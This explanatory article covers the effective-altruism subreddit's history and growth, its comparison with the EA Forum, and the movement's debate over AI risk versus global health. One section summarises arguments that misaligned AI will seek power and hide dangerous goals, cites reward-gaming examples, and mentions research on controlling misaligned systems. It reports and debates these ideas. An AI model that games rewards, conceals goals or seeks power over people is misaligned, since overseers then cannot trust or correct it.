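# r/EffectiveAltruism: Reddit's effective-altruism community, AI risk, longtermism and the FTX collapse

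## What the subreddit is and how it grew

r/EffectiveAltruism is the main community for effective altruism on Reddit, a discussion site that consists of a great many topic-based communities, or subreddits. It opened in September 2012, took over from an older subreddit called r/smartgiving in February 2016, and had about 22,000 subscribers at the start of 2023.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and field of research whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others, and act on what they find. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Effective Altruism* attributes a similar definition to the movement's leaders and adds that it describes a project rather than a set of moral commitments. People can therefore take part while disagreeing about how much anyone is obliged to give. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, some members donate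 to charities they judge effective, while others do research, press for policy changes or build up the movement's own organisations.

The movement's website, in *Find the best ways to help others*, groups its projects under global health and economic development, animal welfare, and existential risk and the long-term future. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and many in the movement consider advanced AI a source of such risk. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, has strongly influenced the third cause. Members compare problems such as malaria, factory farming and AI risk to decide which should get additional money or work, a process they call cause prioritisation.

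On a subreddit, users post, comment, and vote each other's contributions up or down. Volunteers, called moderators, do most of the supervision. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*, a filing with the state of California, explains that each community has its own rules in addition to the sitewide content policy, and that the users who create and maintain the community set and enforce its rules. Social Media Collective's *What Just Happened on Reddit?* (2015) contrasts this with sites such as YouTube and Facebook, which have large paid staffs to review content; Reddit relied mostly on its volunteers and traditionally gave them a good deal of autonomy in return.

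Everything here about the subreddit comes from posts by people who helped run it, growth statistics, surveys, papers and news, not from the subreddit's own threads. These sources can establish dates, sizes and what the people in charge wanted the subreddit to be, but they can't show what its users think or how a typical discussion goes. Opinions from other effective-altruism sites are no substitute, because those sites may attract different people.

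### From r/smartgiving to r/EffectiveAltruism

The first subreddit, r/smartgiving, is slightly older than the name "effective altruism". Jeff Kaufman announced it on his blog on 28 November 2011, in *Setting Up a Giving Subreddit* (2011). Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston, was for a time "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. He later moved to work on pandemics. When he came across sensible writing about charity, his options were to write a whole post in response or to think "good writing!" and move on. He wanted somewhere to share the links and discuss them. He had already posted a few as examples and planned to add about one a day from a longer list until the subreddit could sustain itself. Readers who didn't use Reddit could send him links to post for them.

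A week later, on 5 December, people connected with Giving What We Can and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours voted to name their joint umbrella charity the "Centre for Effective Altruism". According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism*, nobody planned for "effective altruism" to become the name of the whole movement, but it did. A second subreddit opened under that name on 17 September 2012.

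Hurford and Savoie write in *Is EA Growing?*, a 2017 collection of statistics on the movement, that the two had been "simultaneous EA subreddits since September 2012". This could be read as meaning that both began that month, which would conflict with Kaufman's post of ten months earlier. Rice's dates, taken from the creation times on the subreddits' moderator pages, put the start of r/smartgiving at 27 November 2011, the day before Kaufman's announcement. Hurford and Savoie probably meant only that both subreddits existed from September 2012.

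r/EffectiveAltruism remained minor for more than three years. In September 2014 it had 108 subscribers, while the older r/smartgiving had 928. r/smartgiving was the default until 28 February 2016, when the community deliberately moved to r/EffectiveAltruism. Hurford and Savoie give the date of this "intentional migration" but no reason for it. The name is a likely reason. By 2016 the movement had conferences, books and a Wikipedia article under the title "effective altruism", and someone who discovered the movement through these would have been unlikely to search Reddit for "smartgiving".

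On 25 September 2016, a moderator with the username kbog introduced the subreddit to readers of the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site. In *Effective Altruism subreddit*, kbog (2016) called it "a newer discussion community", because although it was four years old, it had been the main subreddit only since February. It had over a thousand subscribers. kbog offered it as a place for less formal discussion, where people could bring small questions or half-formed ideas.

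Much of the pitch was about Facebook, where a large share of the movement's conversation then took place. Reddit let people take part anonymously, and its format suited discussion and voting, whereas kbog thought Facebook's encouraged low-effort reactions and sharing. Some Reddit users interested in effective altruism also did not want to open a Facebook account just to join in, so the movement was losing their ideas by relying so heavily on Facebook.

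Kaufman had started r/smartgiving as a place for links, but the subreddit no longer accepted them. A reader of the announcement asked why and was told that links nobody read or discussed had been filling it up. Anyone with a particularly good link could still post it as a discussion with a short summary.

### The subscriber figures

The best figures on the subreddit's early growth come from research prompted by concern that the effective altruism movement might be shrinking. In 2017, kbog pointed out on the EA Forum that the annual survey of effective altruists had drawn 1,837 participants that year, down from 2,532 in 2015. Peter Hurford, who worked on the survey, and Joey Savoie looked for other signs of growth or decline. For Reddit, they used redditmetrics.com, a site that tracked subscriber counts. Their main table shows new Reddit subscribers rising steeply, but the row combines two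 subreddits, using r/smartgiving for the first year and r/EffectiveAltruism for the next two. An endnote gives the separate counts.

| Twelve months to August | r/smartgiving | r/EffectiveAltruism | New subscribers in the main table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 928 to 1,236 (+308) | 108 to 199 (+91) | 308 |
| 2016 | 1,236 to 1,466 (+230) | 199 to 1,068 (+869) | 869 |
| 2017 | 1,466 to 1,559 (+93) | 1,068 to 2,552 (+1,484) | 1,484 |

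The move makes these figures hard to interpret because, as Hurford and Savoie acknowledge, anyone who subscribed to r/smartgiving and then joined r/EffectiveAltruism counts twice. r/smartgiving already had more than 1,200 subscribers at the time of the move, so in principle all 869 people who joined r/EffectiveAltruism that year could have come from there. Double counting can't explain the whole rise, though. By August 2017 the new subreddit had 993 more subscribers than the old one, so at least 993 accounts subscribed only to the new one. Together the two had between 2,552 distinct subscribers, if everyone on the old subreddit had also joined the new one, and 4,111, if nobody had.

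Adding the two subreddits' gains together gives yearly totals of 399, 1,099 and 1,577. On these figures, growth accelerated most in the year of the move, when double counting should also have been at its worst. The following year still shows real growth, but a smaller jump than the main table suggests. Hurford and Savoie were wary of finding a trend in two or three data points.

Between September 2016 and August 2017, r/EffectiveAltruism had about 65,350 pageviews, or roughly 180 a day, according to the traffic figures Reddit showed moderators. Traffic was probably rising, because a commenter gave August figures of 2.5k and 9.5k, apparently visitors and pageviews, when the average month had about 5,400 pageviews. The EA Forum had 390,463 pageviews over the same twelve months, six times as many, although kbog had described overall activity on the two sites as comparable. That description may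 have been accurate for the number of posts and comments. The movement's main Facebook group had 13,407 members at the end of August 2017, about five times as many as the subreddit.

Hurford repeated the exercise for 2018 in Rethink Priorities' *Is EA growing?*, this time with direct access to the subreddit's traffic panel as a moderator. The panel went back only one year, so Hurford reused the traffic from September 2016 to August 2017 as the estimate for 2017 and compared it with traffic from 5 January 2018 to 4 January 2019. Neither period covers the last four months of 2017. Subscriptions kept growing in 2018, but much more slowly. Hurford described an "explosion of interest" in both the subreddit and the movement's newsletter in 2017 that did not recur.

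The two surges may have had little in common. The newsletter's surge followed heavy advertising on Facebook, which then stopped. Hurford's general explanation for the slowdown in people discovering effective altruism was that its organisations had chosen careful messaging over wide readership. This fits a newsletter, which an organisation can choose whether to advertise, better than it fits a subreddit run by volunteers. *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth* lists the subreddit among the signs that the movement grew between 2015 and 2018, while Google searches and views of the Wikipedia article stagnated. The list draws on Hurford's numbers, so it adds no independent evidence.

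In May 2022, twsummer (2022) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the subreddit's subscriber count at the start of 2023, in *How many subscribers will the Effective Altruism subreddit have on January 1*. The question resolved at 21,990, between eight and nine times the August 2017 count. That is growth of about 50% a year, slower than in the year to August 2017, when the subreddit more than doubled. But it gained more people per year, around 3,600 on average compared with 1,484 in the year to August 2017. The two counts don't show how growth varied from year to year between those dates.

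### What a subscriber count leaves out

The subreddit's 22,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 were a large number for effective altruism. Two and a half years earlier, Moss (2020), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, had estimated that the whole movement had about 6,500 active members, with a plausible range of roughly 4,700 to 10,000. Active members had engaged with several articles, podcasts or events and considered the movement's principles at least sometimes when making career or donation decisions. About 2,300 of them were highly engaged. Moss later estimated that this highly engaged group was growing by around 14% a year. Even if the whole movement had grown at that rate, it would have had fewer than 11,000 active members by the end of 2022, less than half the subreddit's subscriber count. Most subscribers therefore probably had only a passing interest in the movement, or had once had one.

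A subscriber count is a poor way to detect a loss of interest, such as the one that followed the failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, because few people bother to unsubscribe. r/smartgiving's count rose by 93 in the year to August 2017, after the community had left. A commenter on Hurford and Savoie's post argued that the Facebook group's membership could likewise be expected to rise even if the movement shrank, because people who lose interest tend to ignore a group without leaving it.

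The subscriber count is also a poor measure of activity. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), a paper on an experiment in 33 subreddits, treats subscribers, daily visitors and weekly contributions as separate quantities. Two of its subreddits, ten and eleven years old, dealt with ethics and philosophy and had between one and ten million subscribers each. One drew more than a million visitors a day and the other fewer than 100,000.

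In September 2025, Reddit replaced the member count on each subreddit's page with two figures, according to Tubefilter's *Reddit is revamping its metrics to emphasize content creation*. "Visitors" is a weekly count of the different people who viewed the subreddit, which Reddit averages over the previous 28 days. "Contributions" is the number of posts and comments over seven days, excluding those that moderators or others removed. Reddit argued that subscriber totals often reflected a community's age more than its current activity. These totals also missed people who read without joining, and Reddit told users in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that most subreddits do not require membership to post or comment.

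The new weekly visitor counts are a more useful measure, but they can't be compared with the earlier subscriber totals, which rose from 108 in 2014 to 21,990 in 2023, or with the 2017 pageviews. TechBriefly's *Reddit removes subscriber counts, adds 7-day metrics* (2025) noted that moderators can still see the subscriber total, while the public cannot. In 2017, Reddit had also withdrawn the option that let moderators publish their traffic statistics. Anyone updating Hurford's figures would now need a moderator's help to get both subscriber totals and pageviews.

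## How it differs from the EA Forum

The EA Forum opened in 2014 and belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), whose Online Team maintains the software, moderates discussions and organises events on the site. In May 2025, the team considered closing the forum and sending its users to r/EffectiveAltruism. Sarah Cheng, who then led the team, described the idea in *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum* (2025).

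Cheng set out three ways to spend less. The team could stop developing new features and only keep the site working, let the Forum become a bulletin board where organisations posted news and nobody expected much discussion, or shut the Forum and use the subreddit. The post was an exercise and did not change the team's strategy. Cheng thought a halt to new features was plausible, but called both the bulletin board and the move to Reddit "very unlikely". The debate took place on the EA Forum, so people who prefer Reddit probably had little part in it.

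### Features

The subreddit and the EA Forum work in much the same way, partly because the Forum began as a fork of Reddit, meaning that its developers started from Reddit's code and modified it. A Forum team member explained this in July 2023, when Lizka Vaintrob and the rest of the team took questions from users. Posts, comments and karma, the score that votes produce, all came from Reddit. In Wildeford's *Open Thread #40* (2018), a commenter had already remarked that the subreddit and the Forum barely differed in concept and that "people just use them differently".

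Cheng's comparison found many shared functions and a longer list of losses:

| Function | r/EffectiveAltruism | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short posts, comments, voting | Yes | Yes |
| Pinned posts, question sessions, welcome messages | Yes | Yes |
| Separate votes for quality and agreement | No | Yes |
| Linked series of posts, recommended further reading | No | Yes |
| Audio versions of posts | Only if the team made them separately | Yes |
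| User data for estimating the movement's size | Not available to CEA | Available to CEA |
| Checks on people who vote from several accounts | Weak | Stronger |
| Advertising | Yes | No |
| Control over the site's future | Reddit | CEA |

The EA Forum has separate agreement votes, so a reader can mark a comment as both valuable and wrong, while a Reddit vote combines the two judgements. In *EA Forum update (June 2025)*, Cheng reported that the team had sharpened this distinction by changing the text beside karma votes, which is now about whether a contribution is valuable rather than how much readers like it. Because the team controls the software, it can also build tools for single events, such as the voting system for its Donation Election.

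Anyone can verify these differences in features, but they may matter less than their number suggests. In *Some quick responses to Nuño's article about EA Forum stewardship*, Cheng named AI-narrated audio as one of the team's best features for engagement and estimated that it added about eight hours of use a day, roughly 3% of the 240 hours a day that users spent on the Forum in early 2025. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), Cheng recalled being surprised by how little the technical work affected usage, even when a change had seemed certain to help.

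### The cost of a "glorified subreddit"

People had complained about the Forum's cost before the 2025 exercise. In a July 2023 question session, the team said it spent about $2 million a year, three-quarters of it on eight full-time employees. One user called the site a "glorified subreddit" and pointed out that some Reddit moderators handled about a hundred times as much content without pay.

The team budgeted only $20,000 a year for contract moderators, or 1% of its spending, though some salaried staff also moderated. Most of the budget went on developing the site and exploring new projects. The critic objected to this too, asking whether the team could have achieved nearly all of it by copying the software of LessWrong, a related discussion site, and making small changes.

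The team replied that a single developer had done much of the work between 2018 and 2021, on a far smaller budget. It argued that the Forum encouraged longer and better discussion than Reddit, organised its archive better, and kept out advertising and unrelated material. These qualities attracted the users who made the site valuable. The team conceded that some of the same conversations would have happened on a subreddit anyway.

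Another user objected that this defended the Forum as a whole, when the question was whether the last $1.8 million was worth spending. This is a good objection, because the Forum could be much better than a subreddit and still cost too much. Cheng later responded with an internal analysis of what one additional engineer contributed, in which the whole 90% confidence interval lay above break-even. But the model had more than 100 factors, people within CEA disagreed about it, and Cheng had not published it, so outsiders could not check the result.

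Some users calculated the Forum's cost per hour of engagement more simply. A commenter on *What did the conferences cost to run?* divided the $2 million by the Forum's usage and got $7.50. In June 2025, another commenter got $6.17. The rates are similar only because spending and usage had both fallen. If the two commenters used the same measure, their figures imply that usage fell from about 730 hours a day to 240.

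The second commenter doubted that users would pay $6.17 an hour and concluded that CEA should spend less on the site. Another user replied that the benefits go mainly to the people whom the Forum's readers later help. This user estimated that their own work over four years was worth at least $1 million, credited the Forum with at least a fifth of that, and divided by 500 hours of reading to get $400 an hour. That figure depends almost entirely on the user's estimate of the value of their own work. Neither figure is enough to decide whether discussion should move to Reddit, because some of the benefit of an hour on the Forum would remain after a move.

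By 2025, closing the Forum would have saved much less. The Online Team had shrunk to six people and a budget of about $1.6 million by October 2024, according to *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes*. In May 2025 it had five people, who spent the equivalent of three full-time jobs on the Forum, so closing it would have saved three salaries and the cost of hosting. A few weeks later, Cheng put the cost of 2.5 full-time staff at about $600,000 a year before some overheads, so three would have cost around $720,000. CEA's operating costs in 2025 were $21.8 million, according to its progress report *Building sustainable momentum* (2026).

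### Reasons to move

Apart from the money, Reddit's main attraction is its audience, because its recommendation system might show posts about effective altruism to people who would never look for the EA Forum.

Reddit is also easier to join. On the Forum, facilitators approve new accounts, and in June 2025 nobody was officially responsible for this at weekends, so newcomers sometimes waited several days. The site can also be intimidating. In the comments on *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025), one user complained of a dry, academic tone and a pressure to "act like a robot". The Forum has a "quick takes" section for less polished writing, but some users still missed the informality that kbog had offered on the subreddit in 2016. Anonymity, another of kbog's selling points, hardly distinguishes Reddit from the Forum, where kbog and many others have posted under pseudonyms.

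In January 2025, Cheng conceded that if the EA Forum, the subreddit and the movement's corner of Twitter were all starting with no users, Cheng would not be confident that the Forum was the right place to bring everyone together. But the Forum was already the closest thing to a central online space, and Cheng thought improving an existing site would be easier than building a new one.

### Reasons to stay

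A move would put that advantage at risk. Cheng expected many users to drop out and thought the community would be hard to rebuild. The 2016 move from r/smartgiving to r/EffectiveAltruism is a weak counterexample, since people only had to join another subreddit on a site they already used.

Vaintrob, by then a former member of the Online Team, argued that a platform's form affects what people write on it. If the Forum merely began to look like Reddit, Vaintrob expected far fewer serious posts, many of which would never get written anywhere else. Vaintrob therefore called it "almost irrelevant" that Reddit allows long posts, because people wouldn't write them there. Vaintrob also thought the damage would be hard to reverse, and that even pausing the Forum to reconsider its future would probably kill it, since few people would come back. Nobody has tested these predictions.

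One reader's experience of searching both sites offers a more concrete reason to keep the archive on the EA Forum. The reader, who regularly searched several academic subreddits, could find relevant posts about as easily on Reddit as on the Forum, but in-depth comments and related posts were much harder to find on Reddit and usually required Google. Following up an author was also harder, because a Reddit user's history was likely to mix the subject of interest with hobbies such as sport.

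Cheng also worried that people would usually overlook the subreddit's posts among everything else in the Reddit app. Cheng rarely read serious posts on Reddit, going there "for the memes and drama". One commenter had heard privately from effective altruists who struggled with compulsive use of other sites, and thought the Forum made it easier to get the content they wanted without losing hours to it. For years, the Forum reported new karma only once a day by default, to discourage constant checking, but in 2025 it switched to immediate notifications because new users expected them. By 2026 Cheng had concluded that drama was the biggest driver of engagement on the Forum too, and produced its worst comment sections. The two sites probably differ less in this respect than Cheng's first comparison implied.

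### Culture and moderation

Cheng judged the subreddit's culture to be "pretty far from where we'd want it to be", though heavy moderation could probably change it. The post gave no examples or figures, so this is an impression from someone who ran the Forum and knew it much better than most. Pageview counts from 2016–17, the best matched measurement of the two sites, show that the Forum had more traffic but don't measure the quality of discussion on either.

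The Forum's users had similar impressions of Reddit in general. In 2023, one user who sympathised with the complaint about cost still rated the Forum's moderation much higher than that of any open, busy subreddit they knew. Another suggested that people constantly move between subreddits and bring low-effort habits with them, while the Forum's users are more isolated. A third warned that unpaid moderators of large subreddits had a high rate of "meltdowns".

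Subreddits can still develop cultures of their own. A participant in the same discussion pointed to r/AskHistorians, where moderators delete answers that cite too few sources. Such a culture may be hard to sustain as a community grows. One commenter on Cheng's January post had watched several subreddits change as a few people posted less thoughtful material, casual readers voted it to the top, others imitated it, and long-standing contributors left. The commenter had seen similar changes on Discord and Facebook.

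A commenter on the May 2025 post proposed that somebody moderate the subreddit for a few months as a trial, to see whether it improved. CEA would consider moving the Forum to Reddit only much later, if the trial succeeded. The commenter doubted that it would, and knew of no comparable academically minded group that had made Reddit its official home. Another user suggested watching r/forecasting, which Nuño Sempere, a frequent Forum contributor and critic of its management, had just relaunched. Because Sempere's aims and competence seemed similar to those of the Forum's moderators, the result might show how much of the difference came from Reddit itself.

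### The Forum in 2026

CEA has kept the Forum open with fewer staff. Cheng estimated that the team's work on it in 2026 amounted to slightly more than 1.5 full-time jobs. In July that year, Cheng announced a move to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, having handed responsibility for the Forum and its moderators to Toby Tremlett.

The team is also rebuilding the software, although it has less than one full-time engineer for the site. Etherington (2026) wrote in *EA Forum Update* that the old code was expensive to host and slow to change, and that the team wanted the Forum to thrive "in perpetuity" even if CEA could not restore its staffing. The first new pages, which receive just over 80% of the traffic, went live in June, and Etherington expected the rest to take 12 to 18 months. A reader asked why the Forum couldn't use ready-made software, and another user replied that generic packages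 lacked features such as agreement votes and polls.

Usage of the EA Forum spiked in 2022, when MacAskill published a book on longtermism and FTX collapsed, then declined through 2023 and 2024 before levelling off. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy et al., 2026) reports that 11,419 people logged in during 2025, compared with 11,318 the year before. The number who read at least 20 posts and also wrote a post or comment went from 1,809 to 1,798. CEA's public dashboard may not have more recent figures, because CEA staff said in the comments on the same post that they had given its upkeep a lower priority.

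The EA Forum's figure of 11,419 users counts only people who logged in during a single year, so it can't be compared with the subreddit's subscriber total.

Over the same year, CEA more than halved the staff time it spent on the Forum. The stable figures suggest that the site doesn't need three full-time staff to survive, at least in the short term. The staff cut also weakens the financial case for Reddit, since closing the Forum would now save about half as many salaries as in May 2025.

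Current plans would make the Forum less like a subreddit. In July 2026, Tremlett's *The Featured Page* introduced a homepage of posts chosen mainly by moderators, who look for work that could change how an impartial altruist uses money or a career. They leave out most announcements, job adverts and discussion of the community itself. Most other posts with more than 100 karma appear automatically, as a check on the moderators' biases. Tremlett expected the movement's growth and AI-generated text to bring many weak posts, and thought selecting the best posts would take less work than removing the rest. Tremlett later wrote that the page was likely to stay.

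Cheng, too, preferred a smaller, healthier Forum to a larger one that resembled the rest of the internet, and favoured letting moderators reject posts, as LessWrong's do. One user disliked the new homepage because it would draw still more readers to already popular posts. The user, who had asked many questions on the Forum, expected to get fewer answers.

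## Whether AI risk and the long-term future should come first

No published study seems to have measured what r/EffectiveAltruism's members think about AI risk or longtermism, so this section describes the dispute in the wider movement. The closest research, *What does Reddit actually talk about when it discusses AI*, covers 6,374 posts from across Reddit. It sorts them into 23 clusters, on subjects from job losses to whether machines can be persons, and finds the discussion of AI safety fragmented.

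In *EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather Evidence*, a 2022 discussion on the EA Forum, a commenter who used to frequent the subreddit wanted plenty of visible talk about poverty in "outer EA outposts" like it. The commenter feared that people would otherwise see only talk of AI and think the movement was a cult, but personally thought existential risk mattered more. This was advice about public relations, so it doesn't show what subscribers believed.

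### Three answers

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, while still publishing careers advice on many others. In March 2025, it announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that new work would concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert. Its staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, though far from guaranteed, and wanted to influence the transition before laws and norms were in place.

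80,000 Hours kept its older articles online and still listed jobs in other fields, but set a higher bar for those jobs. It called the change a bet and conceded that other causes would become more neglected. It did not think that everyone who wanted to do good should work on AI.

Other people want the movement to return to causes with firmer evidence. The 2022 discussion took place as FTX's founders were starting to fund longtermist work on a large scale. One participant had discovered effective altruism through its advice on charities, and was surprised that most people at an online conference in 2020 talked about AI safety and wild animals and relied more on philosophical arguments than on trials. The participant hoped for a rebalance towards "the old EA, at least until malaria is actually eradicated". Another commenter thought the movement had caused such disappointments by failing to explain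 that it had always allowed for both donations backed by solid evidence and long shots that would occasionally do enormous good.

Global health's share of the discussion has fallen more than its share of the funding. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2026) approved $418 million in grants between February 2025 and January 2026, to more than twice as many organisations as the year before. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. That is nearly double what it had given them over the previous ten years, although it described the increase as a "one-off surge".

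In 2025, William MacAskill proposed a "third way" for effective altruism, instead of fading away now that AI safety had become a field of its own or retreating to its original causes. He argued that the movement should keep working on global health, animal welfare, AI safety and biosecurity, and add neglected questions about how society will manage the arrival of AGI, such as whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, what character they should have, and how to stop a small group from using them to seize power. He suggested that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on these questions for now, rising to 30% or more.

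One critic of 80,000 Hours' decision worked on AI full-time and largely accepted longtermism, but still favoured a mixture of causes. The critic thought the top cause was too uncertain for a central organisation to choose only one, especially an organisation that attracts people through a general wish to do good. *EA survey cause prioritization*, a report on an earlier survey of the movement, gives this worry some support, since 31.5% of respondents thought they probably would not have got involved if the movement had not worked on their own top cause. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff accepted that the audience might shrink, but replied that careers differ so much in their impact that the change could still do more good.

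### What people in the movement prioritise

The latest figures come from the 2024 EA Survey, in which about 1,850 people rated causes. AI risk and global health tied for first place, with roughly 70% of respondents considering each a top or near-top priority. AI risk received the highest rating from 35% of respondents, global health from 30%, animal welfare from 21% and biosecurity from 15%.

This is a large change from 2015, when global health was the clear favourite. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that at least half of respondents still wanted every cause on the list to receive significant resources. But only AI risk and animal welfare have gained support since 2022.

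Involvement in the movement predicted people's answers better than age, gender or student status did. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. Most of the subreddit's subscribers are probably only loosely attached to the movement, so they might lean towards global health too, but that is a guess.

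Support for work on AI has grown without any growth in longtermism. On average, respondents were neutral about whether long-term impact is the most important consideration in doing good, but they split into two camps. Agreement fell very slightly between 2022 and 2024. People who agreed rated AI risk higher, but longtermism can't explain why support for AI work kept rising.

### How likely and how near a catastrophe is

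The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a leading argument that AI is an existential risk. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. In his argument, making such systems "aligned", so that their goals fit what people want, will be much harder than making misaligned systems that still look attractive to use. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people, and humanity will eventually lose all control, which will be an existential catastrophe. The conclusion depends on every step, so it can be no more probable than the least probable one.

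The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the steps about misalignment and power. Supporters usually defend these steps with the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with different goals will all pursue it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument depends on the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, out of concern for other people's welfare and the rule of law.

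Some AI systems have pursued the wrong goal. One system, rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions far better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

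That test is weak evidence, though. It suggests the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, which is different from avoiding such plans while working alone on a long task. Thorstad also acknowledges that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. The paper's conclusion is only that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong claim. A reader who agrees should lower their estimate of the risk, but has no reason to put it at zero.

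Some sceptics reject such estimates altogether. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, two speakers considered it invalid to put any probability on AI doom because the scenarios depend on unknown mechanisms. Five thought known threats such as nuclear war, climate change and engineered pathogens outweighed AI doom. Two others argued that if the danger is centuries away, people living closer to it will be better placed to act.

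Progress in AI has badly weakened the argument from distance, and it is now hard to defend a plan that assumes powerful AI is centuries away. Opinions about timing still swung during 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* recounts that new models improved greatly at mathematics and coding but still could not reliably book a flight, which led a senior employee of one AI company to expect AGI later than before. By January 2026, many people thought a new generation of AI agents was overcoming this unreliability, and agents have improved a great deal since.

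In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference, found it dominated by AI, and wrote an article worrying that speculation about a technology that didn't exist would distract the movement from poor people and animals. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, published in April 2026, Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that this had been a mistake. A 2024 forecast of $520 billion in AI infrastructure investment in 2026 had sounded extravagant, but actual spending was on course for $650–700 billion.

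Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which has long taken AI risk seriously, and good forecasters are easy to pick out afterwards. Even so, the general point seems right: people in the movement saw the importance of AI years before most institutions did. But their good record is on how fast AI improves, not on whether it will kill everyone, and Matthews does not claim otherwise. The progress of 2026 makes that question more urgent but mostly does not affect Thorstad's objection.

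### Whether more money or work reduces the danger

Someone can believe that AI is very dangerous and still doubt that a donation would make it safer. A commenter discussing Matthews's essay accepted that the movement had been right about the technology, but couldn't name a breakthrough in making it safe. AI companies want reliable products, and their customers don't want systems that nobody understands, so the companies might have paid for much of the same safety research without donations.

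Defenders pointed to better-staffed government institutes, independent organisations that test AI models, training programmes for researchers, and work by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Many people took lower pay to get this started, and doing it early has some value even if others would have done it later. These intermediate results show that the movement put people in useful places, but nobody knows how much it changed the probability of a catastrophe.

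In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj replied to Matthews that being right early may even have done harm. For example, early discussion of superintelligence could have helped start the race to build it by interesting future founders of AI companies and bringing some of them together. If so, that is a serious charge against the movement's past work, but a weaker reason to stop now, since the race is already under way.

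Malaria charities can offer much better evidence. GiveWell's *Why is it so expensive to save lives?* (2021) traced what a $4,500 donation achieved. The money paid for buying and distributing 1,001 nets, and the 795 that people used protected 1,431 people. After allowing for deaths that nets don't prevent and for money that other funders would have supplied, GiveWell concluded that the donation probably saved one life. Every one of these numbers may be somewhat wrong, but researchers can check them all.

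Whether AI risk should come first also depends on how many people already work on it. MacAskill observed that technical AI safety now has a strong supply of recruits, and that some companies offer new researchers around $1 million a year, including shares. An additional altruist therefore matters less there than in 2015, which is one of MacAskill's main reasons for favouring questions that AI companies have less incentive to study.

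### How much future people count

Longtermists add that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. The "total" view of population ethics adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so on that view even a small reduction in extinction risk would then be enormously valuable.

Some critics reject the view because they hold a person-affecting view, under which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist don't miss anything. Others give extra weight to suffering and fear that the future will contain too much of it. A commenter in the 2022 poverty discussion said they had seen no strong case that someone with a person-affecting view could do more good by preventing extinction than by working on global health.

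Longtermism doesn't automatically favour AI, either. Another commenter, a longtermist for about 30 years, chose global poverty as a main cause partly because of longtermism. The commenter reasoned that when people escape poverty, their descendants and neighbours benefit too, and did not want a civilisation that spread across the galaxy but still let many of its members suffer from preventable problems.

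Concern about AI does not require longtermism either. If the danger is near, it threatens everyone now alive, and their deaths count even on a person-affecting view. MacAskill thinks the AI transition will be so fast that ordinary concern for the next few generations is enough to justify preparing for it. One critic of 80,000 Hours replied that this shows only that AI risk matters, and that ranking it above malaria or factory farming still requires longtermism or something like it, though whether it does depends on the numbers.

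### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a donor has $3 million to spend. In 2024, GiveWell estimated that saving a life in Nigeria with seasonal malaria medicine cost about $3,000. A monthly course costs $1.37 and a child receives 4.4 courses on average, so $3,000 protects about 500 children for a season. At $3,000 per life, $3 million saves about 1,000 lives.

The AI figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the comparison works, not estimates of the effect of AI-safety donations. The calculation counts only the 8 billion people alive today, values their lives equally, and assumes that $3 million achieves 0.3% of what $1 billion would.

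| | Favourable to AI safety | Danger less likely | Money less useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone | 5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Share of that risk an extra $1 billion removes | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Expected lives saved by $3 million for AI safety | 24,000 | 240 | 240 |
| Expected lives saved by $3 million for malaria | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the favourable case, $1 billion removes 2% of a 5% extinction risk, lowering it by 0.1 percentage points. The donor's share of the funding lowers the risk by 3 in a million, which for 8 billion people means an expected 24,000 lives saved. That is 24 times as many as the alternative, counting only people already born.

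The result depends on how much $1 billion lowers the risk. If the reduction is smaller than about 1 in 24,000, spending on malaria comes out ahead. A donor might expect so small a reduction because they think a catastrophe is very unlikely, as in the middle column, or because they accept a 5% risk but doubt that money does much to lower it, as in the last column. Nobody has measured the effect, so reasonable people can disagree about which option is better.

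The AI columns differ from each other by a factor of 100, so uncertainty about malaria hardly matters by comparison. The recent surge in funding might use up the cheapest opportunities, although Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* lists another $100–200 million a year that one charity could spend on expanding seasonal medicine. Even if the cost per life doubled, the donation would still save 500 people.

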